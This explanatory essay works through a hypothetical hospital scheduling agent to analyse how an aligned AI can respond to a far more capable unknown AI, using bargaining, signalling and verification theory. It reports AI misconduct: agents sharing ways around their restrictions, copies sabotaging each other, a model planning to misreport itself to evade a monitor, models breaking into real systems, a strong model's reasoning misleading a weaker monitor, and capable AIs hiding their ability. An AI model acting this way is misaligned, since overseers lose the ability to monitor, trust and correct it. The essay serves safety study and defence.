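# How an aligned AI should respond on meeting a far more capable unknown AI

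## The encounter and the four possible responses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step towards a task, carries it out with software tools, looks at the result and repeats the process. Companies and private users now use such agents to book, buy, schedule and write code, and an agent working on the open internet will sometimes meet an AI it doesn't know. The two will often have roughly similar ability, but the case is harder when the other system is far more capable and the agent cannot check who sent it or what its goals are. Few people have written directly about how an agent that faithfully serves its own side should act in that case. Most of the relevant work comes from bargaining theory, the study of promises and threats, and experiments in which agents of comparable ability met.

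The *aligned AI* is the weaker system in this encounter. It tries to do what its principals would want and does not undermine their ability to watch, correct or stop it, but it can still be slow, ignorant or wrong. Its *principals* are the people and organisations whose instructions it has reason to follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a principal as the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and to whom others will trace its actions. The *stranger* is the far more capable AI whose identity, goals and limits the aligned AI cannot verify. It may give excellent advice or orders, but neither makes it a principal.

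Agents already meet other agents through channels that nobody approved. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documented about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's shared answers and ways to get around their restrictions. In July of that year, about 700 agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No recorded case yet involves an agent meeting another that is far more capable than itself.

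### A hospital scheduler receives an offer

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group's scheduling agent has failed to fix a fault in the group's booking software. An unknown AI contacts the agent, solves the problem in seconds and offers the repair in return for access to the hospital's systems. The agent's principals are the hospital group and the staff who instruct it.

Such contact can happen in ordinary settings. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies for a framework commissioned by the Australian government, found that by mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. However, consumers' agents had begun to use services that companies had built for the public. A booking interface that is open to those agents is also open to an unknown AI.

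### Who runs it, what it wants, how capable it is

Reid and colleagues use the term "counterparty opacity" for the condition in which no authority vouches for the other agent, so nobody can establish its incentives, capability or behaviour in advance. An organisation in that position cannot even assume that the other party is an AI. These unknowns are worth considering separately, because evidence about one often doesn't resolve the others.

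The hospital's agent should first ask who runs the stranger. The message might carry the name of the software's own supplier, but *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authenticating agents, lists forged identity among the attacks to expect. An adversary can build a fake agent that claims a legitimate identity, or impersonate a real one. According to *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proper check between organisations would require an identifier that an outsider can verify without earlier contact. The outsider would also need a way to check which model and prompt are actually running, since the agent's behaviour depends on both. The hospital's agent has neither for the stranger. Even people with plenty of time and material can get stuck at this stage. The investigators at collusion.wiki had thousands of posts to read and still had to infer whose agents had written them.

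The stranger's goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, are a separate matter. Neither first impressions nor a reputable operator can establish them, since an agent can pursue a task in ways its operator never asked for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers set three copies of a Claude model to translate the same server program into three different programming languages, without telling any copy about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon mistakenly assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, when all three were following incompatible instructions. The hospital's agent could also make the opposite mistake and take a trader for a benefactor.

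An observer can, in principle, infer something about an agent's goals from what its past actions have brought about. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this method. If those consequences have a compact description, they may be the agent's goal, and the observer can expect more of the same without being able to predict any single move. But the method requires a track record, and an aligned AI meeting an unknown AI doesn't have one to examine.

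The stranger's ability is also hard to judge. An agent's own account of its ability is a poor guide, and *AgentDID* includes claimed capabilities among the things that a compromised agent may misreport. Watching the stranger repair booking software shows the least it can do at that task, not the most, and it may be much better at other things. Even that minimum is uncertain, because an AI that had planted the fault would also find the cause in seconds.

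### What a large capability gap changes

A small capability gap mostly costs the weaker side money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, participants were randomly assigned either the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant a deal favored neither side, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05.

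A modest lead in capability also does not make an agent exploit weaker ones. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared twelve models in simulated commerce and found no tendency for the stronger ones to do this in their messages. A model's capability rank had almost no correlation with its rate of misaligned messages (−0.07).

An AI that is far more capable than another may be able to predict the weaker one, persuade it, and make plans it can't follow. The evidence for these abilities is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from other settings.

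One party can predict another most easily if it can run a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move before choosing its own. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits, but both players can benefit when mistrust is the only obstacle to cooperation. An agent built on a widely available model is an obvious candidate for simulation. Today's agents can be easy to predict even without it. In one of its multi-agent experiments, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for a branch of their code.

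A larger model is not necessarily better at this, though. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models as seekers and hiders against an opponent that models another agent's learning, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored worse in both roles than the 3-billion-parameter version. Qwen2.5 is an old model family, and the difference between its two sizes is not comparable to the capability gap considered here, so the result is little more than a reason not to assume that prediction improves smoothly with scale.

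The evidence on persuasion is better, but the clearest of it concerns AI persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI shifted opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. Its edge over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Much of the advantage therefore came from delivering more information faster, and it may shrink between two AIs, since both can write quickly.

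*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three processes. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its own reasoning. Deception gives the target false premises. Coercion threatens and penalizes the target. In one test, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. An assistant instructed to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs, compared with 36.3% when instructed to persuade and 69.7% when instructed to deceive. None of these pairings had a capability gap close to the one between the stranger and the aligned AI, so deception can be effective without such a gap.

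The stranger's evident superiority may by itself make the agent more likely to defer. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), high-status agents were more persuasive and low-status agents complied more often with harmful requests. An agent that has just watched a stranger do in seconds what it could not do at all might take on the junior role unprompted, though this is conjecture.

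The argument about planning is older and relies more on logic than on measurement. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates it with chess. Anyone who could predict exactly where the computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue, so a weaker player cannot list a stronger one's best moves in advance. In the worse version of the problem, the weaker side would not recognise a winning plan even if they saw it. For example, someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not know enough physics to tell that it cools a house.

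However, some domains are small or well understood. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. *strong uncontainability*, an essay on the same idea, gives chemistry as a domain whose rules people know precisely enough to limit what any intelligence could do with them, and human psychology as the opposite, with many unknown pathways and past exploits that often came as a surprise. A booking interface is a larger domain than it looks because people read its messages.

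### The four responses

*Deference* means letting the stranger's judgement or instructions replace one's own. The scheduling agent grants the access and installs the repair because a system much better at the job recommends it. AI developers' rules about other agents bear directly on this choice. *Negotiation* means exchanging offers and accepting only terms that serve the principals and fall within the authority they gave. The agent might trade limited access, which the hospital can revoke, for the repair. *Containment* means limiting what the stranger can do to the aligned AI or through it, mainly by closing channels and running nothing the stranger supplies. *Raising the alarm* means telling one's principals that the encounter is happening, through a channel they read rather than a log nobody opens.

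An agent can combine these responses. It can close the channel and alert the hospital in the same minute, or keep talking to the stranger on condition that a person approves any deal. Deference is hard to combine with the others, because an agent that has handed over its judgement will raise the alarm only if the stranger advises it to. An agent that drops the connection and tells nobody has contained the stranger without reporting it, so silence is not a fifth response.

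Comparing the responses requires four terms from bargaining theory. The *disagreement point* is what each side ends up with if bargaining fails. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling test, it was no meeting, which was the outcome of 34.9% of the persuasion runs and 13.4% of the deception runs. For the hospital, it is a booking system that still has its fault. *Leverage* is what a party can withhold from the other, or the loss it can impose on it. The scheduling agent can withhold access but has little other leverage. A *commitment* is a step that binds a party to a future action even if it would later prefer another. *Cheap talk* is any statement, true or false, that the speaker can make without giving anything up, such as the stranger's assurance that it means well.

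Without commitment, deals that both sides want can fail. Kovařík and colleagues open with an investor, Alice, who could give a company's AI $100,000 to manage. Honest management would earn $50,000 for the two to split, but the company could also have its AI fake a malfunction and keep all $150,000. Alice expects this and leaves her money in the bank, so both miss out on the profit. This is a *commitment problem*, in which one side will later gain by breaking the deal and nothing can stop it from doing so. If Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI's code beforehand, the game has an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. In the hospital's case, the scheduling agent needs the reassurance, but only the stranger could plausibly run a copy of the other side.

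### The payoffs in the hospital case

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the stranger is helpful, a 25% chance that it is a self-interested trader, and a 5% chance that it is hostile. The table gives the hospital's payoff in arbitrary units, where ignoring a harmless stranger is worth 0. Both the case and the numbers are invented.

| Response | Helpful (70%) | Self-interested trader (25%) | Hostile (5%) |
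|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | +10 | −10 | −1000 |
| Negotiate for limited, revocable access | +6 | +3 | −200 |
| Contain without reporting | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Raise the alarm and wait | +4 | 0 | −10 |

Deferring to a helpful stranger gets the full repair at once. A trader with the same open access takes more than the repair is worth, and a hostile system with full access to a hospital's records and rotas can do far more damage. Limited access gains less from a helpful stranger and leaves a small net gain with a trader. It cuts the worst loss to a fifth, but some loss remains because a system that can out-plan the agent may do its harm before anyone revokes its access. Silent containment still scores −20 against a hostile stranger, which can try another part of the hospital group where nobody is watching for it. The +4 for raising the alarm reflects a repair that staff check and accept later,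 and the −10 reflects harm done before they respond.

The percentages are the agent's beliefs before any checking, and nobody has data to estimate them. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat any unknown counterparty as possibly adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. In the table, the choice of response changes the hospital's result by 10 points if the stranger is helpful, 13 if it is a trader and 990 if it is hostile, so the advice matters even when the chance of hostility is only 5%.

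## What a weaker system can verify about a stronger one

The hospital's scheduling agent starts with a 5% chance that the stranger is hostile. It can lower that figure only by observing something that a hostile stranger would be less likely to produce than a harmless one. Assurances are the weakest evidence of this kind, and good behaviour and gestures that require a sacrifice are slightly stronger. A mathematical proof can be nearly conclusive, but only about the statement it proves.

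### Assurances

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who doesn't. The sender sends a message, which doesn't itself affect either side's payoff, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning alone, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the fact lies. The receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

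*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), gives a numerical example that fits the hospital with a little relabelling. The booking fault has a severity of 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the hospital wants its response to match. The stranger wants a response 3/16 larger than that, perhaps because it sells repairs. If the agent believed every report, a stranger that saw a severity of 0 would report 1/4, because the resulting response would be 1/16 from its ideal, while the response to an honest report would be 3/16 away. Exact honesty therefore can't last. A vaguer message, "low" for the bottom two values and "high" for the top two, can last if the larger value in each pair is likely enough.

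The offer of a repair in return for access is a harder case. Wolitzky points out that when a receiver has two options and the sender always prefers the same one, the sender's messages carry no information. The stranger wants access whether it intends to make the repair or do harm, and it will send whatever message gets it access. An assurance of good intentions therefore does not change the 5% figure.

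Cheap talk can still be useful on narrower questions. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and knows how much each is worth to a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and its honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, a stranger that wants access either way might be truthful about which of two software modules is broken, but only if it has nothing to gain from getting one rather than the other, as it would if one held patient records.

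*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end. At the other end, parties can withhold information but cannot lie. Many statements between people are more than cheap talk because a liar risks a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Anthropic observes that AI agents enter markets with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. An AI that nobody can identify is also hard to punish.

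### Good behaviour

Suppose the stranger does something kind, such as pointing out a second fault for free, and a hostile stranger would do this 95% as often as a friendly one. For simplicity, count every non-hostile stranger as friendly. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of hostility:

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.048

The kind act lowered the estimated chance of hostility from 5% to about 4.8%. In the hospital's payoff table, full access does as well as raising the alarm only when that chance falls to roughly 0.2%, assuming the helpful and trading strangers keep their relative proportions. Going from 5% to 0.2% changes the odds of hostility from 1:19 to 1:499, so the agent needs evidence about 26 times as likely to come from a non-hostile stranger as from a hostile one (499/19 ≈ 26).

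A hostile stranger waiting for access has the same reason to behave well on the 64th occasion as on the first, so 64 kind acts in a row may be little better evidence than one. They would be enough if each were an independent test. The 95% is also a guess, and the true figure may be closer to 100% for a stranger that can predict what the agent will find reassuring.

### Costly signals

An act that is hard to fake should be better evidence. Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) for employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. He later noted in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) that differences in ability may still be hidden soon after someone starts work.

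In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 unit and more able workers produce 2. The same education costs more able workers half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with an education that would cost a less able worker 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers don't enrol, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1, but more able workers do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. Education then separates the two groups even if they learn nothing from it.

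Education works as a signal because the ability an employer wants to learn about also makes education easier to complete. The hospital already knows that the stranger is able and wants to learn about its goals, but ability makes almost any impressive gesture easier for helpful and hostile strangers alike. A free security audit that took a human firm three weeks would be some evidence of the firm's commitment, but the same audit would be little evidence of commitment from an AI that finished it in seconds.

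Demanding a gesture that requires a larger sacrifice may make matters worse. Suppose a helpful AI would sacrifice up to 10 units of resources to gain access, a hostile one would sacrifice up to 100, and the gesture takes the same amount from both. Either AI would make a gesture that takes less than 10 units, but only the hostile one would make a gesture that takes between 10 and 100, so in this invented example a large gift from an unknown AI is a bad sign.

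A better signal is one that would hinder a hostile stranger's aims more than a helpful one's. For example, the stranger could hand over the repair without asking for any access, or accept a delay while the hospital's staff review its work. Either might stop a hostile stranger from getting what it came for, while a helpful one would lose little. Neither is conclusive, since the repair itself might be harmful and a sufficiently persuasive stranger may expect to get past the reviewers.

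### Hidden capability

The agent could also be wrong about how large the capability gap is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a paper mainly about bargaining between humans and AI, includes a proof about when capable AIs hide their ability. In its model, whether an AI is highly capable and whether it is aligned are independent and random. People see the result of an evaluation and then either halt the AI or let it continue. A highly capable AI can make itself look weaker, at some loss to itself, and the evaluation detects some of the AIs that do this.

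The result needs three further assumptions: people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, highly capable AIs are not too common, and an AI loses less by hiding its ability than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium without randomised strategies, all the highly capable AIs hide their ability, including the aligned ones, because revealing it would get them halted.

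Suppose, using invented numbers, that continuing is worth 10 to the AI and the evaluation catches 20% of AIs that hide their capability. The AI is then better off hiding if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 8. If people gain 1 by letting a weak AI continue and lose 1.6 on average by letting a highly capable one continue, they will keep accepting weak results as long as no more than about 44% of AIs are highly capable.

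Mohseni's evaluators can halt the AI, but the scheduling agent can only break off contact. The same incentive to hide capability arises if the agent deals with modestly capable systems and shuts out far more capable ones, because any stranger that wants to continue then gains by looking less capable. The agent should therefore treat the capability gap it observes as a lower bound, except where the stranger may have staged its success. A rule based on what access the stranger requests would give it less reason to hide its capability. Mohseni similarly advises against letting the decision to halt an AI system depend on capability alone.

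Mohseni also concludes that concealment is not evidence of misalignment. This conclusion is less secure outside Mohseni's model, which assigns aligned and misaligned AIs the same penalty for hiding. If training for honesty raises the penalty for aligned AIs, fewer of them will hide, and catching an unknown AI hiding should count as evidence that it is misaligned.

### Proofs that a weaker party can check

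A weaker system can verify some claims without relying on the stranger's honesty. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little computing power that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that depend on random choices. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

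This small example uses a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised. A hospital shift needs doctor C and at least one of nurses A and B. The stranger claims that exactly three of the eight combinations of available staff cover the shift. The variables a, b and c are each 1 if that person is available and 0 if not. The formula (a + b − ab)c equals 1 if a combination covers the shift and 0 otherwise, so the claim is that its eight values add up to 3. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101.

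1. The stranger adds up the formula over both values of b and c, leaving a open, and sends the result, a + 1. The agent checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The agent picks a random number from 0 to 100 for a, say 7. The stranger's expression gives 8, so it must now show that the formula with a = 7 adds up to 8. It sends 7 − 6b, and the agent checks that 7 + 1 = 8.
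3. The agent picks b = 20, which gives −113, or 89 as a remainder. The stranger sends 89c, and the agent checks that 0 + 89 = 89.
4. The agent picks c = 5, which gives 445, or 41 as a remainder. It then puts 7, 20 and 5 into the original formula itself. The answer is −565, which also leaves 41, so the agent accepts.

If the stranger claims that the total is 4, it needs a false expression in the first step, such as 2a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once. At a = 7 the false line gives 15 and the true one gives 8, so the stranger has to lie again in the next step. The agent does the last calculation itself, which exposes the lie unless the false and true lines happened to cross at the value used in one of the three rounds. The chance of that is at most 1 in 101 per round and less than 3% overall, however capable the stranger is, and the agent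 can make it as small as it likes by using a larger prime than 101. With 300 staff, the agent would evaluate the formula once instead of checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that such a conversation can settle with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It includes working out who wins many board games under perfect play on arbitrarily large boards.

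The guarantee fails if the prover can predict the verifier's choices. If the stranger had known that the agent would pick a = 0, it could have sent 2a + 1, which equals the true expression at a = 0, and then answered honestly. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name illustrate that language models are poor sources of randomness, so the scheduling agent should take its numbers from a proper random number generator.

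A weaker system can also check a stronger one's claim without a conversation if the claim comes with a written proof. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean's website describes a project called Tau Ceti, in which people set the roadmap, AI contributors write and review the mathematics, and the kernel checks the proofs. People can then rely on the results without trusting the AI or being able to find the proofs themselves.

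A weaker system still has to know what claim each proof establishes, and stating a claim formally is a separate task from proving it. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report doing both for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. They proved Dirichlet's theorem, which concerns prime numbers in evenly spaced sequences, but only formally stated the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

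None of these checks reveals the stranger's goals. A hostile AI could write a flawless proof of Dirichlet's theorem, so an agent that put the chance of hostility at 5% before checking the proof would learn that the theorem is true and leave its estimate at 5%. Before the stranger could prove that it means no harm, someone would have to state "means no harm" in a form that a kernel could check, and then show that the statement describes the system actually running. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model.

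The hospital could ask for something narrower, such as a proof that the repair never books two operations into the same theatre. That would be useful, but a repair that met this requirement could still copy patient records to an outside server. Formal proofs about software also usually apply to a model of the program rather than the code that runs. Amazon's cloud business, for example, proves properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, then tests the model against the production code. The hospital would do best to have its own staff write the requirements, including what the repair must not touch, and let the stranger supply the code and the proof, so that for those requirements it doesn't matter who wrote the repair.

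### Identity, code and weights

A digital signature can help the agent identify who runs the stranger. The agent sends a fresh random number, the stranger signs it with a secret key, and the agent checks the signature against a public key that the software supplier has published. A valid signature shows that the other side can use the supplier's secret key, but that key may have been stolen. The signature also doesn't show which model is running or what that model is trying to do.

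Even so, a signature is much better than a label. When Anthropic had agents translate one program into rival languages, a copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version report itself as TypeScript so that a competitor's monitoring script would leave it alone. A script that required a signature would have been harder to evade.

Unlike interactive proofs, signatures depend on the assumption that nobody has enough computing power or mathematical skill to forge one. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A far more capable stranger might know of unpublished attacks, so its valid signature is somewhat weaker evidence than one from an equal.

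The stronger AI might offer to let the weaker one inspect it. Game theorists study how agents can commit to a deal by reading each other's source code, but this works best with short programs whose behaviour is easy to work out from the code. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which are hard to interpret even for the company that trained the model.

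Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to determine what a model believes. In four incidents, Claude models working on hacking exercises broke into real outside systems. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One of them, Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated. To check whether it believed this, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) carried an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive on its own, partly because the tool can produce false translations. If a developer with full access to its own model can't determine whether it believed its environment was real,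 the scheduling agent has little hope of reading a stronger system's goals from its weights.

A stronger system's explanations can mislead a weaker one that reads them. Anthropic had a monitor built on Opus 4.8, a less capable model, review the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. This is probably the closest available evidence on how a weak verifier handles a strong system, and it favours judging an unknown AI by what it does. But removing the reasoning would not always help. In another of the incidents, the monitor probably caught the problem only because the model described the harm in its reasoning.

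### Whether agents notice a liar

An agent may have the means to check a claim and still not use them. In August 2026 Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

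Anthropic compared the models with a simple policy that averages all reports and with one that drops a scout once two others contradict it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally closed more of the performance gap between the two policies.

The scouts were scripts, however, and three of the four were honest. A far more capable liar could avoid contradictions, and with a lone stranger the agent would have to find a second report elsewhere, for example in the hospital's error logs. Asking a second unknown AI is less useful than it sounds, because the two could be copies of one system and agree on the same lie. That would defeat the method Wolitzky describes, in which the receiver keeps two advisers honest by answering any disagreement with an action that both dislike.

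More suspicion isn't always better either. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents on a choice where the facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and the facts that would correct it were split among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A stranger that alone knew about a real danger would face the same resistance, and an agent that discounted information because only one source had it would make that failure more common.

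### Whether the encounter is a test

An unknown, extraordinarily capable AI offering a hospital free repairs looks a lot like a scenario an evaluator would invent. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. This raised the worry that models would behave better when observed.

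The 2026 incidents showed that a model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When security scanners installed the malicious package it had published, the model took the scanners for scripted actors. The difference suggests that the model's commitment to its plan was distorting its judgement, although the 79% doesn't measure how often a fresh copy would mistake a simulated output for a real one.

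More thorough investigation did not solve the problem. In another incident, an internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. In its original reasoning, the model read 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while fresh copies read 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed that part of the incident, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

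The scheduling agent mostly doesn't need to know whether the encounter is a test. Suppose it puts the chance of a test at 90%, and nothing that happens in a test affects the hospital. Every expected payoff in the hospital's table then shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the ranking of the responses stays the same. If the hospital will use the test results to decide how far to trust the agent, the agent has another reason to act as it should in a real encounter. It should not change its response because the stranger says that none of this is real, since a hostile stranger would have good reason to say so.

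Newer models do better here, though not reliably. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their figures may overstate what they would do in a real system.

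Clear limits on the task worked better than hints that the situation was real. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it recognised as real because it assumed the exercise covered it. Adding a record that the company was years old made almost no difference. A banner prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The scheduling agent can check the hospital's permissions just before it grants any access, without first deciding whether the stranger is real.

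## Deferring to the more capable system

The hospital's agent could defer to the stranger in three ways. It could believe the stranger's claims, such as that a clash between two time zones caused the booking fault. It could obey the stranger, granting access because the stranger recommends it. Or it could yield, giving up resistance that would change nothing while still thinking the stranger is wrong. An agent can do any one of these without the others. For example, a patient can believe a diagnosis and refuse the operation, and a shopkeeper can hand the till to an armed robber without agreeing to work for him.

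### Believing a better judge

The case for believing the stranger is that a better judge is right more often. Suppose the agent answers yes-or-no questions about the booking software correctly 60% of the time, the stranger manages 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the agent is right on 3% of questions (0.60 × 0.05), and only the stranger is right on 38% (0.40 × 0.95). When they disagree, the stranger is therefore right about 93% of the time (38/41).

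That calculation assumes the stranger is honest. If there is a 5% chance that it is hostile, and a hostile stranger always gives the wrong answer, the stranger is still right in about 86% of disagreements. A small chance of hostility barely affects which answer the agent should believe, but it can change whether the agent should act on that answer. If acting on a true answer gains the hospital 10 units and acting on a false one loses it 1,000, the agent needs to be more than 99% sure the answer is true before it acts.

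### Handing over a decision

Economists have long studied a manager who can either make a decision or hand it to a better-informed subordinate with different aims. A simple version of their model applies to the hospital, where the agent must decide how many nurses to roster for a holiday weekend. The hospital's loss is the square of the error, so being wrong by 6 nurses is nine times as bad as being wrong by 2.

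Let *a* be the typical size of the agent's error, *s* the typical size of the stranger's, and *b* the gap between the number the stranger aims for and the number that suits the hospital. If neither side's errors lean in one direction, the expected loss is *a*² when the agent decides and *s*² + *b*² when the stranger does. Handing over the decision pays only if

*a*² − *s*² > *b*²

The left side is the gain in accuracy, and the right side is the loss from differing goals. Suppose the agent is typically off by 6 nurses and the stranger by 2, but the stranger works for a staffing agency and aims 3 nurses too high. The agent's decision has an expected loss of 36 and the stranger's has 4 + 9 = 13, so the hospital does better if the agent lets the stranger set the roster. If the stranger aimed 7 too high, its expected loss would be 53, and the agent should set the roster itself.

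Even a stranger that never made a mistake could reduce the hospital's loss by at most 36, so handing over the roster is a bad choice whenever the stranger's target is more than 6 nurses from the hospital's. The loss from differing goals has no upper limit, and a more capable system can push further towards its own aims. A wider capability gap therefore doesn't, by itself, strengthen the case for obeying.

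The agent doesn't know *b* either. If there is a 95% chance that the stranger shares the hospital's target and a 5% chance that its target is 30 nurses away, *b*² averages 45. The expected loss is then 49 if the agent hands the decision over and 36 if it decides for itself. An agent that knew the bias could ask the stranger for a number and subtract the bias, but a stranger that foresaw this would inflate the number further, which is again the problem with cheap talk. The model also covers only one decision about one weekend. With access to the hospital's systems, the stranger could keep making decisions that the agent never meant to hand over.

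### Yielding when resistance is useless

Suppose the stranger already controls the booking system. The agent could fight back by revoking every account and halting all bookings, but the hospital would lose 20 units in missed appointments. If the stranger threatens a loss of 1,000 units, yielding is better for the hospital unless fighting back has more than a 2% chance of preventing that loss.

It is hard for an agent to know when resistance is useless, because much of the evidence will come from the unknown AI, which gains if the agent gives up. If the unknown AI asks for access, it probably can't get it as easily without the agent's help, so refusing will usually achieve something. Even an agent that has lost control of a system doesn't have to help the unknown AI run it or keep quiet about what happened.

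### Bostrom's cosmic host

The most ambitious argument for deferring to more powerful minds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). Bostrom asks whether humanity, and any superintelligence it builds, should respect norms that hold among the most powerful agents in existence. He is not discussing obedience to whichever strong agent an AI happens to meet, though someone defending such obedience might borrow his reasoning.

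Bostrom starts from the premise that there is probably a "cosmic host", which is an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host could be whoever is running our simulation, if we live in one, or the powerful god that some religions believe in. It could also be advanced civilisations elsewhere, which would exist if the universe is infinite or extremely large, or perhaps in other universes, which some physical theories imply. Humans might also build a superintelligence that later qualifies as a cosmic host.

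Nobody has observed a member of this host, however, and Bostrom grants that the part of the universe we can observe may contain no other civilisation. A superintelligence that nobody has built yet has no rules for an AI to respect. Advanced civilisations might also not want to influence anyone else. They could hide from one another, leave others alone on principle, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient. If most are like this, the few that do want influence have a weaker claim to represent the cosmos.

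The next premise is that the host's members may share norms. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might converge on similar values, or might coordinate through contact or by modelling one another's choices. They could also influence places they can't reach. For example, the host might decide how to act in a region it controls based on how it expects people here to behave. If people here care about what happens in that region, they would then have a reason to behave as the host wants.

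Each route has problems. Messages between distant civilisations could take millennia, making agreements slow to reach and harder to enforce. Modelling works only if the parties reason similarly enough to predict one another, which minds with very different origins may not do. Bostrom accepts that the host's members might be in conflict or have nothing to do with one another. If one member is much stronger than the rest, its rules may hold only because it can easily impose them. Such domination gives weaker parties the same kind of reason to comply that the robber gives the shopkeeper.

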